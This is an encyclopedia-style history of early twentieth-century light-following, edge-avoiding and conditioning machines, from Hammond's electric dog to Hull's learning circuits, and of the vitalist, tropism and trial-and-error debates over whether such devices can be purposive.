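# Whether simple mechanical devices can exhibit adaptive or goal-directed behaviour

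## The question and the terms in which it is argued

Since the early twentieth century, engineers, psychologists and physiologists have built simple machines that behave in some respects like animals. These machines follow a light, run a maze, acquire a conditioned response or recover their balance after a disturbance. Builders and critics have disagreed for just as long over whether any of this counts as adapting or having a goal. One of the simplest examples is a cart that steers towards a lamp. It carries a battery, a driving motor and two light-sensitive cells, one on either side of its nose. A second motor turns the front wheel towards the side whose cell receives more light, and points it straight ahead when both cells receive the same amount. In a dark room with one lamp burning, the cart drives to the lamp, and if it is knocked off course on the way, it turns back towards the light.

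People disagree about what more, if anything, the cart would need in order to be seeking the lamp. Some say it needs nothing more. Others would require it to find a way round a chair, stop on arrival, or make the trip better the tenth time than the first. A different kind of objection is that light does the cart no good, or that the person who wired it wanted it at the lamp but the cart itself wants nothing. A machine can satisfy one of these demands and fail the next, so two people who watch the same cart may agree about everything it does and still disagree about whether it is seeking the lamp.

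The simple devices in question consist of clockwork, motors, relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes) and at most a few valves, the vacuum tubes that amplified signals before the transistor. A few later ones use matchboxes or gels instead. "Mechanical" therefore covers more than gears and levers. None of the devices has a stored program, a list of coded instructions in a memory; each one's behaviour follows from how its builder put the parts together. Cordeschi (1991), in *The Discovery of the Artificial*, a history of the machines that psychologists designed in the 1930s, notes that "artificial" then meant little more than "inorganic", and that the link with computation came later. Simple devices are useful in the argument because their builder can draw the whole mechanism on a sheet of paper, which leaves no unexamined part where a purpose could be hidden.

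Adaptation differs from goal-directed behaviour. Goal-directed behaviour tends to reach or keep a certain state from varied starting points and despite disturbance, though whether that is enough for having a goal is disputed. Adaptation is a change in how a system responds that makes it do better, by some standard, in its surroundings. The cart's behaviour is goal-directed but not adaptive, since it follows the same steering rule on every trip. A machine could also adapt without being goal-directed. Suppose a buzzer regularly sounds before a blast of heat, and a machine comes to close a shutter at the buzzer alone. The machine has adapted, if avoiding heat is the standard, but its behaviour is not goal-directed, because it makes one fixed movement and does nothing further if the shutter jams.

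### Vitalists and mechanists

The first of these machines became part of an old dispute about animals. In the seventeenth century, Descartes held that animal bodies are very complicated machines and that only human beings have souls. According to William McDougall's *Psychology* (1912), later materialists asked why a human being should be anything but a still more complex machine. McDougall, a British psychologist then at Oxford, became the best-known opponent of that suggestion.

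By his time the mechanists held that physics and chemistry would eventually account for everything an organism does. Among them were the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who took a light-following machine as support for his view that light forces an insect's movements, and John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who wanted psychology to confine itself to observable behaviour. The vitalists held that living things contain a non-physical factor that guides physical processes towards an end. Their best evidence came from embryos, which had led the German embryologist Hans Driesch to vitalism. McDougall relied on the same facts: the embryos of many species, cut in half or badly deformed, restore their normal proportions and develop into normal animals. Similarly, a length of willow twig grows leaf buds from its upper end and rootlets from its lower end, whichever end is kept up. Machines such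 as looms and printing presses do not restore themselves in this way when cut in two.

This was partly an argument from what physiology had not yet explained. McDougall wrote that nobody had given a purely mechanical account of any organic function, even the secretion of a tear or a drop of sweat, and he treated the mechanists' confidence as an act of faith. He had a point in 1912, though a gap in knowledge is weak evidence for a non-physical agent. He and the writer H. S. Elliot debated the matter in the journal *Bedrock* in 1912 and 1913. Jusmani (1969), in *McDougall's hormic theory and its influence on subsequent psychological thought*, reports that McDougall thought vitalism compatible with the conservation of energy. Elliot, who called his last article an obituary notice, thought the word "vitalism" referred to nothing in particular.

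Mechanists also had a constructive reply. In *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), the American psychologist Edwin Holt argued that when the nervous system combines reflexes, the whole animal responds to a particular thing in its surroundings, a response that no single reflex shows. On this view, one need not look for the purpose in any component. Holt admitted that no one had yet observed in enough detail how reflexes combine.

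Each side was thus relying on future physiology, and a machine could provide some evidence. If purposive behaviour requires a non-physical factor, an assembly of wire and motors should not be able to produce it. Building a machine on the principles of a theory to see whether the behaviour appears was later called the synthetic method. A success would show that the mechanism is sufficient for that behaviour, but not whether animals work in the same way.

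Vitalism still seemed defensible in 1930. That year, in *The Hormic Psychology*, a chapter for Murchison's *Psychologies of 1930*, McDougall listed prominent biologists who had turned against mechanism. One was the physiologist J. S. Haldane, who dismissed as "clap-trap" the claim that physiology was revealing the mechanism of life. McDougall concluded that the mechanistic ideal was losing its dominance in biology, but biology instead moved further towards it.

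### McDougall's marks of purposive behaviour

McDougall matters to the history of the machines because he said what a machine would have to do. The psychologist William James had drawn a similar line in 1890. Sticks and stones, in a passage that *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* reprints, "never seem to move for the sake of anything, but always when pushed". McDougall made the contrast with a billiard ball and a guinea-pig. The ball lies where one puts it, and after a push it rolls until its momentum is gone or a cushion deflects it. A guinea-pig on a lawn runs for its hole. Taken together, his writings give seven marks by which purposive behaviour differs from the motion of the ball:

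1. Spontaneity. The guinea-pig sets off without a push.
2. Persistence. Turn it away and it heads back as soon as the hand withdraws, and it keeps on until it arrives or has no energy left.
3. Variation of means. When one movement fails the animal tries another, although nothing outside it has changed. A starfish on its back tries its arms in various ways until it gets a grip on the ground.
4. Stopping when the end is reached. The activity ceases once the animal has got what it was after.
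5. Preparation. The solitary wasp has a nest ready before she drags home the caterpillar that will feed her young.
6. Improvement with practice. A dog may take a direct route home through country it knows, and wander a good deal in country it does not.
7. Response of the whole organism. The starfish rights itself by a combined action of all its parts, whereas a reflex may involve a single limb.

Jusmani, drawing on McDougall's *An Outline of Psychology* (1923), connects the last mark with anticipation. On this account, a hungry cat's movements are a total reaction to past as well as present experience, directed by a food goal that the cat at least dimly expects.

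The cart meets only some of the criteria on this list. It certainly persists, and it starts by itself if having a charged battery counts. It turns left or right depending on where the light falls, but if a chair blocks its path, it pushes at the chair until the battery runs down, and McDougall looked for variation in exactly this situation. It does not stop at the lamp, it prepares nothing, and its hundredth trip is the same as its first. Another switch or two might correct some of these failings.

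McDougall disagreed, writing in 1912 that the growth of an egg makes weaving and printing machinery look "ridiculously simple", though he considered complexity the lesser difference. Living processes tend towards an end, get round obstacles and right themselves after gross disturbance, and he found nothing analogous in the inorganic world. He defended this view in a public debate with Watson in Washington in February 1924. In his remarks, as he printed them in *Fundamentals of Psychology* (McDougall, 1929), he maintained that the mechanical hypothesis fails even for the simplest cases of animal learning, and that mechanisms cannot create anything. He quoted the chemist Frederick Soddy, who could no more imagine lifeless mechanism developing the power of choice than an engine growing so complex that it produced an engine driver. The audience sided with McDougall by a small majority, according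 to his *Postscript* (McDougall, 1929). The machine builders were most occupied with a narrower objection, which Cordeschi identifies as the claim that no one could build a machine that changes its behaviour on the basis of memory.

In 1912 this reads like a prediction about machines rather than a consequence of what McDougall meant by "purposive". He defined behaviour by facts that anyone can observe, and he allowed that science might one day explain all seemingly purposive action mechanically, or discover behaviour in inorganic things. But he also allowed that a lower kind of activity might resemble purposive action without involving conscious direction, and so be "not truly purposive". By 1930 he had made conscious direction part of the theory, which now listed five essential facts of goal-seeking. An observer can check three of them: the activity moves towards the goal, tends to continue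 until the goal is attained, and then ends. The other two are that an awareness of the situation and of the goal, however vague, guides the activity, and that progress brings pleasure and failure the reverse. A machine might show all seven outward marks and still lack these two, and an observer could not tell.

The same chapter separates two sources of purpose. A thing may serve a purpose given to it from outside, as theologians believed natural objects fulfil their Creator's intentions, or it may act from its own desire for a result it foresees. McDougall was arguing that people and animals have the second kind of purpose. He was not discussing machines, but his distinction applies directly to them. By that distinction, the cart has what philosophers call a derived purpose, because its goal belongs to whoever wired it.

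Two replies came from people interested in building such machines. Cordeschi recounts that the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, writing in the early 1940s, accused McDougall of having only "rigid" machines in mind, ones without feedback. The criticism seems fair, because McDougall's examples are looms, presses and penny-in-the-slot machines, although steam engines had by then carried speed governors for more than a century. The other reply concerns McDougall's claim that nobody can usefully describe what animals do without words that imply goals. In 1931 the biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky said something very similar about complicated machines, arguing that an observer who does not know beforehand what a machine is for has to say that it "knows", "desires" or "tries". McDougall took the need for such words as a sign of real striving, whereas Rashevsky thought that a machine's complexity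 and unpredictability were enough to create that need.

### Conditioning, the law of effect and feedback

Most of the machines work on one of three principles, two of which came from the study of animal learning. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov discovered the first of these two, conditioning. An untrained dog salivates when food is in its mouth, but not when it hears a bell. If an experimenter repeatedly sounds the bell just before giving food, the dog comes to salivate at the bell alone, which is called the conditioned response. The response fades if the bell keeps sounding and no food follows (extinction), and partly returns after a rest (spontaneous recovery). Similar sounds also evoke it, but more weakly. The food arrives whether or not the dog salivates, so conditioning does not depend on the response achieving anything. To copy the basic effect, a machine needs a connection that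 forms when two events occur close together in time and that can weaken again.

According to the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated, an act that brings satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation, and one that brings discomfort becomes less likely. Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes with food outside. A cat would claw and bite at everything within reach until it happened to work the catch, and over repeated trials the useless movements dropped out. McDougall remarked that the law awkwardly suggests "an effect that somehow causes its cause". But there is no circularity, because the result of an act changes the cat and so affects only its later acts. McDougall conceded that the theory, in which pleasure "stamps in" the successful act, is strictly mechanistic. The builder of a machine that learns this way has to choose a physical event to stand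 in for satisfaction.

In negative feedback, the difference between the present state and a target state drives action that reduces the difference. Suppose the lamp stands 40 degrees to the left of the cart's heading, and once a second the cart turns through half the remaining angle. The error falls to 20 degrees, then 10, then 5. If someone then kicks the cart so that it points 30 degrees further away from the lamp, the error jumps to 35 degrees, and the same rule reduces it to 17.5, then 8.75. A cart with a clockwork instruction to turn 40 degrees left and drive straight on would do equally well until the kick, but would then miss the lamp.

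The size of the correction also matters. If the cart turns through a multiple *k* of the error *e*, the error after one step is (1 − *k*)*e*, which shrinks towards zero only when *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is 2.5, an error of 40 degrees on one side becomes 60 on the other, then 90 and 135 on alternating sides, and the cart never settles.

Feedback and the law of effect both use the outcome of an action to govern action, and they are easy to confuse. Cordeschi cites the psychologist O. H. Mowrer for the distinction that feedback corrects a response while it is going on, whereas the law of effect changes what the organism will do later in the same or a similar situation. The cart's steering therefore gives it a kind of goal-directedness but no learning. In 1943, a well-known definition would identify purposive behaviour with this kind of feedback.

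### Four kinds of test

Four tests recur in arguments over the machines. A behavioural test depends only on what the machine does, for instance whether it persists, varies its movements and stops at the end. A test of mechanism depends on whether the right kind of process, such as feedback or an inner representation of the goal, produces the behaviour. A test of origin depends on whether the goal came from the machine itself or from the person who designed or uses it. A test of usefulness depends on whether an observer can predict or explain more by describing the machine as having a goal than by describing only its parts.

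## The electric dog and Loeb's theory of forced movement

In 1912 two Americans working on radio-controlled torpedoes produced a machine much like the cart that steers towards a lamp. The inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. proposed it, and his employee Benjamin Miessner designed and built it with a mechanic, Joseph Broich. Newspapers called it the electric dog. Hammond had been reading Jacques Loeb on why moths fly into flames, and that March he sent Miessner a two-page letter with a rough sketch of a wheeled device that would do the same. Miessner wrote in *On the Early History of Radio Guidance* (1964) that the sketch needed much more invention, because its two steering magnets constantly pulled against each other and relays sensitive enough to work with light cells could not carry the current the magnets needed. He was writing half a century later, after the two men had fallen out, so he may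 have judged the sketch too harshly.

*Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (Loeb, 1918) reprinted Miessner's description of the finished machine. The machine was a box about three feet long, a foot and a half wide and a foot high, on three wheels. A motor drove the front two wheels, and electromagnets turned the rear one to steer. Two five-inch lenses at the front looked like large eyes. Each lens had a cell behind it made of selenium, an element whose electrical resistance falls when light strikes it. A screen stuck out between the lenses so that light from one side reached only one cell. When a cell's resistance fell far enough, a sensitive relay closed and worked the heavier switches for the motor and the steering.

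The machine stands still when both cells are dark. Light on either cell starts the motor. If the light reaches only the right cell, an electromagnet also turns the rear wheel so that the nose swings right, which brings the left cell into the light too. Once both cells have enough light, the rear wheel straightens and the machine drives toward the lamp. It followed a flashlight around a room at about three feet a second, though it could not turn in a circle less than ten feet across. If the lamp got too far away, the relays opened and the machine stopped.

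Another switch reversed the motor, so that the machine backed away from the light. If the switch did nothing else, it also reversed the effect of the steering, because a rear wheel that swings the nose right when the machine goes forward swings it left when the machine goes backward. Steering that corrected errors going forward would therefore enlarge them in reverse. A lamp slightly to the right would drift further right until neither cell could detect it and the machine stopped. Miessner had military uses in mind for further changes. He explained in Kenneth Payne's newspaper article *Selenium is Magic Eye Which Sees Hundreds of Miles* (1915) that a readjusted machine could chase a dark object against a bright background, as a torpedo might chase a battleship.

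### Unequal light, unequal muscles

Loeb had put forward the theory behind the machine some thirty years before his 1918 book. It starts from the fact that most animals have matching left and right halves. When an insect's two eyes receive equal light, they undergo equal chemical change. This acts through the nerves to keep the matching muscles on both sides equally tense, and the insect walks straight ahead. If a lamp shines from the left, the left eye undergoes more chemical change. In an insect that goes towards light, the muscles that turn it left then become tenser than those that turn it right, so its next steps turn it left. Once it faces the lamp, both eyes receive the same light, the muscle tensions become equal, and it walks straight to the lamp. An animal that avoids light has the opposite connection and turns away.

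Loeb called such a turn a tropism, a word that botanists already used for the bending of plants towards light. He also called it a forced movement, a term from brain physiology for animals that can only circle to one side after an injury to one half of the brain. In his view, the insect's legs carry it to the lamp without its having any goal there. He held that the study of animal conduct becomes scientific only when it "drops the question of purpose".

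This account has a gap, because an insect facing directly away from the lamp also has equal light on both sides. Loeb filled it with observations by the American zoologists S. J. Holmes and Walter Garrey, who found that light from behind stops a light-seeking insect's forward movement. The electric dog needs no such addition, since a lamp behind it leaves both cells dark and the motor off.

The best evidence for the muscle part of the theory came from Garrey's work on robber flies. When he blackened one eye, the legs on the side of the open eye bent, the legs on the other side stretched out, and the fly walked in circles towards the open eye. To test whether the fly was avoiding the darkness or had formed a habit, Garrey left the paint on for two or three days, during which the covered eye became very sensitive, and then cracked it off. Both eyes now received the same light, so there was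 no dark side to avoid, yet the fly circled the opposite way, towards the newly uncovered eye. This is hard to explain as an attempt to get anywhere in particular. The circling could last an hour or two, until the eyes became equally sensitive again.

### Patten's larvae between two lights

For numbers, Loeb turned to Bradley Patten's experiments on blowfly larvae, which crawl away from light. Patten sent two beams from the same lamps across a small stage from opposite sides, and made one beam weaker by moving the stage nearer to one mirror than the other. A separate light first got the larva crawling across the stage at right angles to the beams. Patten then turned on the beams and measured how far the larva's trail bent towards the weaker one. These are his averages from 2,500 trails:

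| Difference between the two lights (per cent) | Average turn towards the weaker light (degrees) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 8⅓ | 2.77 |
| 16⅔ | 5.75 |
| 25 | 8.86 |
| 33⅓ | 11.92 |
| 50 | 20.28 |
| 66⅔ | 30.90 |
| 83⅓ | 46.81 |
| 100 | 77.56 |

A difference of 50 per cent means that one light was twice as strong as the other, and 100 per cent means that there was only one light. Patten also varied the overall brightness by using between one and five lamps, but this had little effect. At 50 per cent, for example, the average turn stayed between about 19 and 22 degrees, so the larvae were responding to the ratio of the lights' strengths.

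Loeb's theory can account for the size of the turn. The larva has no eyes, but Patten assumed two light-sensitive surfaces on its head, sloping away from each other like the sides of a roof. As the larva turns towards the weaker light, that light strikes its surface more squarely and the stronger light strikes the other surface more obliquely. The larva should stop turning when the two surfaces receive equal amounts. If each surface makes an angle *β* with the body's long axis, and the larva has turned through an angle *θ*, a stronger light *S* and a weaker light *W* balance when

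*S* cos(*β* + *θ*) = *W* cos(*β* − *θ*).

When *S* is twice *W*, the larva turns 20.28 degrees. The equation then holds if *β* is about 42 degrees, which puts the two surfaces about 84 degrees apart. Since the larva's anatomy does not change with the lamps, other light ratios should give the same angle. Patten calculated it for four of them and got nearly identical answers. The averages in the table give between 84 and 87 degrees for every difference from 8⅓ to 50 per cent. At 83⅓ per cent the formula gives only about 68 degrees, so the model of two flat surfaces seems to fail when one light is much stronger than the other.

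Loeb used results of this kind against people who compared an animal going to a light with a lost traveller heading for a lit window. His reply, which he credited to the French biologist Georges Bohn, was that a traveller who sees two lit houses goes to one of them, not to a point in between that depends on how bright the windows are. This is a good argument against the idea that the animal picks a lamp as its destination. It is much weaker evidence that each turn is a direct muscular response to unequal light, because a different process could produce the same average path.

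### What Loeb concluded from the machine

Loeb gave the electric dog a short chapter of its own. His argument runs as follows:

1. Animals are machines, and acts of theirs that look voluntary or instinctive, such as going to a light, are purely physical events.
2. The best proof of this would be a machine that shows the same type of volition or instinct.
3. Hammond has provided one, and he used the tropism theory to do it.
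4. The machine therefore supports both the mechanistic view of animal action and the tropism theory.
5. There is no more reason to ascribe sensations of brightness, pleasure or curiosity to lower animals that go to light than to ascribe them to the machine.

The machine gives the mechanistic view some support, because its relays steered it towards a light without sensation or any non-physical guide. But this support extends only to the behaviour the machine showed, and it lacked several of McDougall's marks of purpose, such as trying another way when the first one fails.

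The support for the tropism theory is weaker. Success with the synthetic method never settles whether animals work in the same way, and here the machine resembles Loeb's insect only loosely. In the theory, muscle tension varies smoothly with the light. A relay is either open or closed, so two lamps bright enough to close both relays would probably send the electric dog straight ahead even if one were twice as bright as the other. Patten's larvae turned 20 degrees in that situation. The reversed machine is also a poor model of a light-avoiding animal, since it backs away facing the lamp, while the animal turns round and leaves head first. Hammond certainly got the idea from Loeb, but a theory that was wrong about insects could still have led to a working machine.

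The conclusion about sensation has a different problem, because the comparison works in both directions. If the moth and the machine behave alike and should be described alike, someone who is sure that the moth wants to reach the flame can conclude that the machine wants to reach the lamp. Onlookers later said much the same of Grey Walter's light-seeking tortoises. Loeb avoids this result only because he and his readers already assume that the machine feels nothing. They assume this because they know how Miessner built it, and nobody had that kind of knowledge about a moth. Loeb would have replied that science cannot measure the sensations of lower animals and so has no use for them, which is a reason to leave sensation out of the explanation but not evidence that the moth has none.

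### Jennings and the method of trial

The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings had already attacked the tropism theory in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (Jennings, 1906). He accepted that many animals turn directly towards or away from a light, but denied that unequal action on the two sides of the body was the general explanation. One of his main examples was *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that swims by beating the hairs on its surface. When it meets something harmful, it backs off, turns towards a side fixed by its own structure, wherever the stimulus came from, and sets off again. It repeats this until some direction takes it out of trouble. Jennings called this the method of trial, in which the animal makes varied movements under stimulation until one of them ends the stimulation.

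He drew more evidence from larger animals. The physiologist William Preyer had slipped a short rubber tube over one arm of a brittle star, a relative of the starfish, and saw the animals get rid of it in five ways. Some scraped it off by dragging the arm, some pushed it off with other arms, and some shed the arm. A fixed response to a stimulus on one side does not easily account for this variety, which is very close to the variation of means that McDougall would later ask for.

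Jennings also quoted Holmes on blowfly larvae, which Patten later used. Holmes had watched a larva in strong light draw back its head, swing it from side to side and put it down again. If the head came down pointing away from the light, the larva usually went that way. If the head met strong light, the larva usually pulled it back and tried another direction. Between two lamps, a larva moving this way would also tend to settle on a heading where swings to the left and right are equally irritating. Patten's averages are therefore compatible with both accounts. His records included a count of the "wig-wag movements" that each larva made when the lights came on.

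An animal can make trial movements in Jennings's sense without learning by the law of effect, since it may search just as long on the hundredth occasion as on the first. Jennings reported Preyer's claim that starfish held between pins escaped faster after practice, but he wanted someone to repeat the experiment before he relied on it.

He was not a vitalist either. By a "random" movement he meant one that the position of the stimulus does not determine, and he held that such movements have causes, partly inside the animal. Loeb complained that nobody could express the "selection of random movements" in the language of physics. This seems too strong, because a machine with very few parts could do it. It would need a single light cell on an arm that swings from side to side, and a relay that drives the machine in the direction of the arm only while the cell is in dim light. The machine would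 work its way out of a bright area without comparing the light on its left and right, though an observer who saw only its path might well mistake it for one of Loeb's machines.

Much of the dispute concerned *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that swims in a spiral and always swerves towards the same side of its body. Jennings and the zoologist Samuel Mast classed its turning to light as trial and error. Loeb answered with a thought experiment by his colleague Frank Bancroft, who imagined a small crustacean that turns directly to light. It swims in a spiral and always veers left because legs have been removed from its left side. Whenever the spiral brought its left eye into the light, its right legs would push harder and it would swerve more sharply to the left. It would reach the light just as *Euglena* does, although its eyes and legs would still be connected as Loeb's theory described.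 Bancroft thought that making the same animal select among random movements would require changing its chemistry and its whole system of connections.

The thought experiment shows that a spiral path is no objection to a tropism. It doesn't show whether *Euglena* works like the altered crustacean, and the argument from the electric dog has the same limitation. Torrey and Hays also defended Loeb's principle for earthworms and blowfly larvae. On the other side, Mast (1911), in *Light and the Behavior of Organisms*, pointed to a question that experiments could test, which was whether light acts on the animal all the time, as in Loeb's theory, or makes it turn only when the intensity changes, as others held. The two are easy to confuse because an animal with a sensitive front end changes the light on that end whenever it turns, even in uniform sunshine. Mast (1916) later concluded that orientation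 differs fundamentally from one organism to another. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, since Garrey's flies are a strong case for Loeb and *Paramecium* is a strong case for Jennings.

Jennings also disagreed with Loeb about what behaviour suggests about consciousness. He agreed that no observation can prove or disprove consciousness in an animal, but long study had convinced him that if an amoeba were large enough for people to meet it every day, they would attribute pleasure, pain, hunger and desire to it on the same grounds as they do to a dog. Jennings showed that the similarity between simple and complex behaviour, which Loeb had used to remove mental terms from descriptions of the simplest animals, could also be used to restore them.

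### Lotka's clockwork beetle

The electric dog moved toward light but gained nothing from reaching it. In *Elements of Physical Biology*, Lotka (1925) described a cheaper machine whose behaviour did benefit it, a toy beetle that runs across a table without falling off the edge. Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician who treated organisms as users of energy, wanted to know how a moving body comes to act in accordance with its surroundings. He thought man-made devices were especially good examples because nothing about how they work is hidden.

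The beetle has no electrical parts. It runs on two toothed wheels, one driven by a spring. One of its two feelers is a dummy, while the other slides along the table top and holds up the front of the body. Just ahead of the driving wheel is a smaller wheel, set crosswise, which normally hangs clear of the table. When the working feeler passes over the edge, it drops, and the front of the beetle sinks a fraction of an inch. The crosswise wheel then touches the table and turns the toy until it is parallel with the edge. The beetle then runs along the edge with the feeler against the side of the table.

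Lotka divided this arrangement into the same parts as an animal's. The feeler is a receptor, or sense organ, which turns a drop in the table into a tilt of the body. The crosswise wheel is the adjuster, which changes the beetle's course in response to the tilt. The wheels are the effectors, which carry out the movement as legs and wings do in animals. The crosswise wheel serves as both adjuster and effector, so these names describe functions that a single part can combine. Lotka also noticed that the process begins and ends outside the beetle. The edge changes the beetle's course, and the new course changes its position relative to the edge.

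By the behavioural definition, staying on the table is a goal of the beetle, because it reaches the edge from many starting points and turns each time. The turn also protects the toy from a fall that could break its mechanism. Lotka described the crosswise wheel as preserving the stability of form that the toy needs to keep running. But the beetle does not adapt, because it makes the same turn no matter how many edges it has reached.

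In *The Thinking Machine*, the American neurologist C. Judson Herrick (1929) allowed that the toy controls its own behaviour and avoids destroying itself, though with only one kind of turn for one kind of situation. A live beetle can make many kinds of turn. Herrick thought that machines could imitate each of them separately, but nobody had yet put them all into one machine. He added that a mechanic designed the toy, whereas the live beetle is a product of evolution. He did not call the live insect's tropisms purposive either, because he kept that word for actions that conscious foresight helps to cause. This excluded both the toy and a moth that flies to a candle.

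## Hull's conditioning machines and the theory of learning behind them

The electric dog and Lotka's beetle did not learn from experience, so neither could be used to rebut the objection that no machine could change its behaviour on the basis of memory. The American psychologist Clark Hull tried to rebut it with machines that formed conditioned responses.

Hull wanted to build automatic apparatus before he became a psychologist. According to *Clark Leonard Hull* (Beach, 1959), polio ended his plan to become a mining engineer, and he then looked for an occupation that involved theory, was new enough for a young man to make his name in, and would let him design machines. He chose psychology. At the University of Wisconsin he built a machine that did the arithmetic for correlating test scores and another that drew the conclusions of syllogisms, and by 1926 he was thinking about one that would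 learn. Shortly before he moved to Yale in 1929, he read a new English translation of Pavlov, whose principles were simple enough to put into a circuit.

Hull also had a theoretical motive. By about 1930 he had concluded that psychology was a natural science with a moderate number of basic quantitative laws, and that all complex behaviour would eventually follow from them. If so, a device that formed conditioned responses could be a component of machines with more complex behaviour. Hull and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced such a device in the journal *Science* in 1929. In a passage that Cordeschi quotes, they argued that psychologists could join units of this kind into systems that learned by real trial and error and eliminated their mistakes. They regarded learning and thought as "by no means necessarily a function of living protoplasm", any more than flying is.

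Other people had ideas similar to Hull's. Cordeschi (2000), in *Early-connectionism machines*, describes a hydraulic machine that the engineer S. Bent Russell proposed in 1913 to imitate the way nervous connections change with use. In 1929 the psychologist J. M. Stephens published a design for an electromechanical machine that would embody Thorndike's law of effect. Stephens had begun by asking whether anyone could build what each neurological account of learning described. He meant this only as a theoretical check, but to his surprise some of the accounts offered "startling possibilities of mechanical synthesis". He then tried to use only explanations of animal learning that would also work in a machine.

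Meanwhile, the reflex theory behind much of this work was under attack. In September 1929 the psychologist Karl Lashley told an international congress at Yale that his experiments on rats with damaged brains had failed to confirm that the brain works by reflexes. Pavlov was in the audience, and *The Reflex Theory and the Psychology of Science* (Clark, 2024) follows the quarrel to his angry reply of 1932, which defended the reflex as the basis of thirty years of productive research. The outcome mattered less to Hull's project than it might seem. He wrote in 1935 that he had never assumed complex behaviour to be made of reflexes, as a wall is made of bricks. His working hypothesis was that the principles found in conditioning experiments also hold for higher behaviour, and a circuit with no nerves could obey those principles.

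### The Baernstein-Hull circuit

The learning component was a U-shaped tube containing mercury and liquid toluene, with a heating wire wound round it. As the toluene warmed, it expanded and pushed the mercury up to a contact, which closed a circuit. When the toluene cooled, the mercury fell and the circuit opened. The tube was therefore a switch that closed some time after heating began and stayed closed for a while after heating stopped.

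In Cordeschi's simplified version of the circuit there are two tubes, a lamp and three push buttons. The lamp stands for salivation. One button stands for food, and the other two stand for neutral stimuli, say a bell and a buzzer. It helps to call one tube the trace tube and the other the memory tube. Conditioning goes as follows:

1. Before any training, the food button lights the lamp and the bell button does not.
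2. The experimenter holds down the bell button for a couple of seconds. This heats the trace tube until its mercury closes a contact.
3. The experimenter then presses the food button. The lamp lights, and because the trace tube has closed, current also flows to the heating wire of the memory tube.
4. The mercury in the memory tube rises until it touches a wire from the bell button.
5. The bell button now has a path to the lamp through the memory tube, and lights it without the food button.

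The order of the buttons matters. If the experimenter presses the food button first, the trace tube is still cold and open, so no current reaches the memory tube and nothing changes. The trace tube thus briefly records that the bell has just sounded, and the memory tube keeps a longer record that food followed. This answered the objection about memory, although the record lasted only while the toluene stayed warm. In the simplified circuit, the record also faded at the same rate whether or not anyone pressed the bell button, which is more like forgetting than Pavlov's extinction. The full circuit had further parts to reproduce more of his results.

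Hull particularly wanted a machine that showed redintegration, a form of conditioning in which an animal receives food after several simultaneous stimuli and each stimulus alone later evokes the response. The circuit appears to do this. If the experimenter presses the bell and buzzer buttons together and then the food button for long enough, the mercury in the memory tube reaches the long wire from the bell button and then a shorter one from the buzzer button. Either button alone will then light the lamp.

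Cordeschi points out that the buzzer button would have lit the lamp even if the experimenter had paired only the bell with food, because the mercury would still have risen to both wires. Pavlov had a different principle for such cases, irradiation, by which a response to one stimulus spreads in a weaker form to others. The circuit even has a resistance that makes the lamp dimmer for the buzzer. The machine therefore gave the output that redintegration requires, but for an unrelated reason. An observer who trained the circuit with both buttons could not tell this from the lamp, but could find out by training it on the bell alone and then trying the buzzer.

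### Storage cells and patterns of sound

The second circuit, which Hull published in 1931 with the electrical engineer Robert Krueger, replaced the tubes with rechargeable cells that start out empty. When the experimenter presses a neutral button together with the food button, the neutral button's cell charges, which represents learning. The neutral button alone then lights the lamp from that cell, and the lamp's brightness shows the strength of the learned response. Continuing to press the neutral button alone drains the cell, which represents extinction. If the cell then rests, it regains some of its strength, as run-down batteries often do, and this represents spontaneous recovery.

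This circuit handled redintegration better. After two neutral buttons are trained together, each lights the lamp equally brightly when pressed alone, but less brightly than both do together. If only one button is trained, a little current still leaks through a resistance into the other's cell, so there is some irradiation too. Redintegration and irradiation now depend on different paths in the circuit. Charge also suits a theory about strengths of response better than a switch does, because it is graded.

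Krueger and Hull ended with a list of things such machines could not yet do, including responding to a particular combination of stimuli and to no other. Nicolas Rashevsky, the biophysicist who had defended psychological descriptions of machines, designed a solution on paper the same year. He regarded learning as a kind of hysteresis, the property by which a physical system's present state depends on its past, as when an iron bar stays magnetic after the magnet is removed. His machine uses nine units of the Baernstein-Hull type in three groups of three. A sound shakes a membrane and sends pressure waves down an air pipe to three gauges, each of which switches in one unit from its group. Current must pass through all three units to reach the lamp. Conditioning the machine to one sound makes the three units for that sound conduct, but a sound that switches in three other units leaves the lamp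 dark.

The machine could in principle single out one of the 27 possible combinations. It would presumably be less selective after learning two. If it learned two sounds that had no unit in common, two units in each group would conduct, and the lamp would light for eight combinations, including six that the machine had not been trained on.

Rashevsky thought that more complicated machines of this kind might even learn a natural language, at "extraordinary expense and work", and he disagreed with the vitalist Driesch on this point. He also argued that such a machine could be said to "try" or "infer" because some of its trials would take place inside it, on a different level from ordinary muscular responses, much as a person may reject several plans before moving. This is a better defence than the one from complexity because it does not depend on the observer's ignorance. A wiring diagram can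 let an observer predict what a machine will do without using words like "desires", but if the machine runs through alternatives internally before it acts, the diagram will show that too.

### Ellson's pendulum

Trial-and-error learning is harder to explain by conditioning, because the animal faces one situation and has to choose among several responses, of which the strongest may be wrong. Hull's explanation, in a theoretical article of 1930, began with redintegration, the process by which one part of a set of stimuli becomes able to evoke a response that accompanied the whole set. Hunger is present while an animal tries one act after another, so hunger alone becomes able to evoke each of them. These competing responses differ in strength, and the strongest occurs first. If it fails, extinction weakens it until another becomes stronger, and so on until one succeeds and food strengthens it.

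In 1933 two Yale researchers, George Bennett and Lewis Ward, built a circuit with two lamps that never lit together, so that after conditioning it had to give one response or the other. In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson built a machine that followed Hull's account more closely. An iron pendulum hung from a spring, surrounded by three electromagnets, X, Y and Z. When Ellson closed the circuit, the pendulum swung to the strongest magnet. An automatic device then changed that magnet's strength by altering the number of turns of wire in use. Z, the correct response, began as the weakest magnet. It gained strength when the pendulum reached it, while X and Y lost strength when it reached them.

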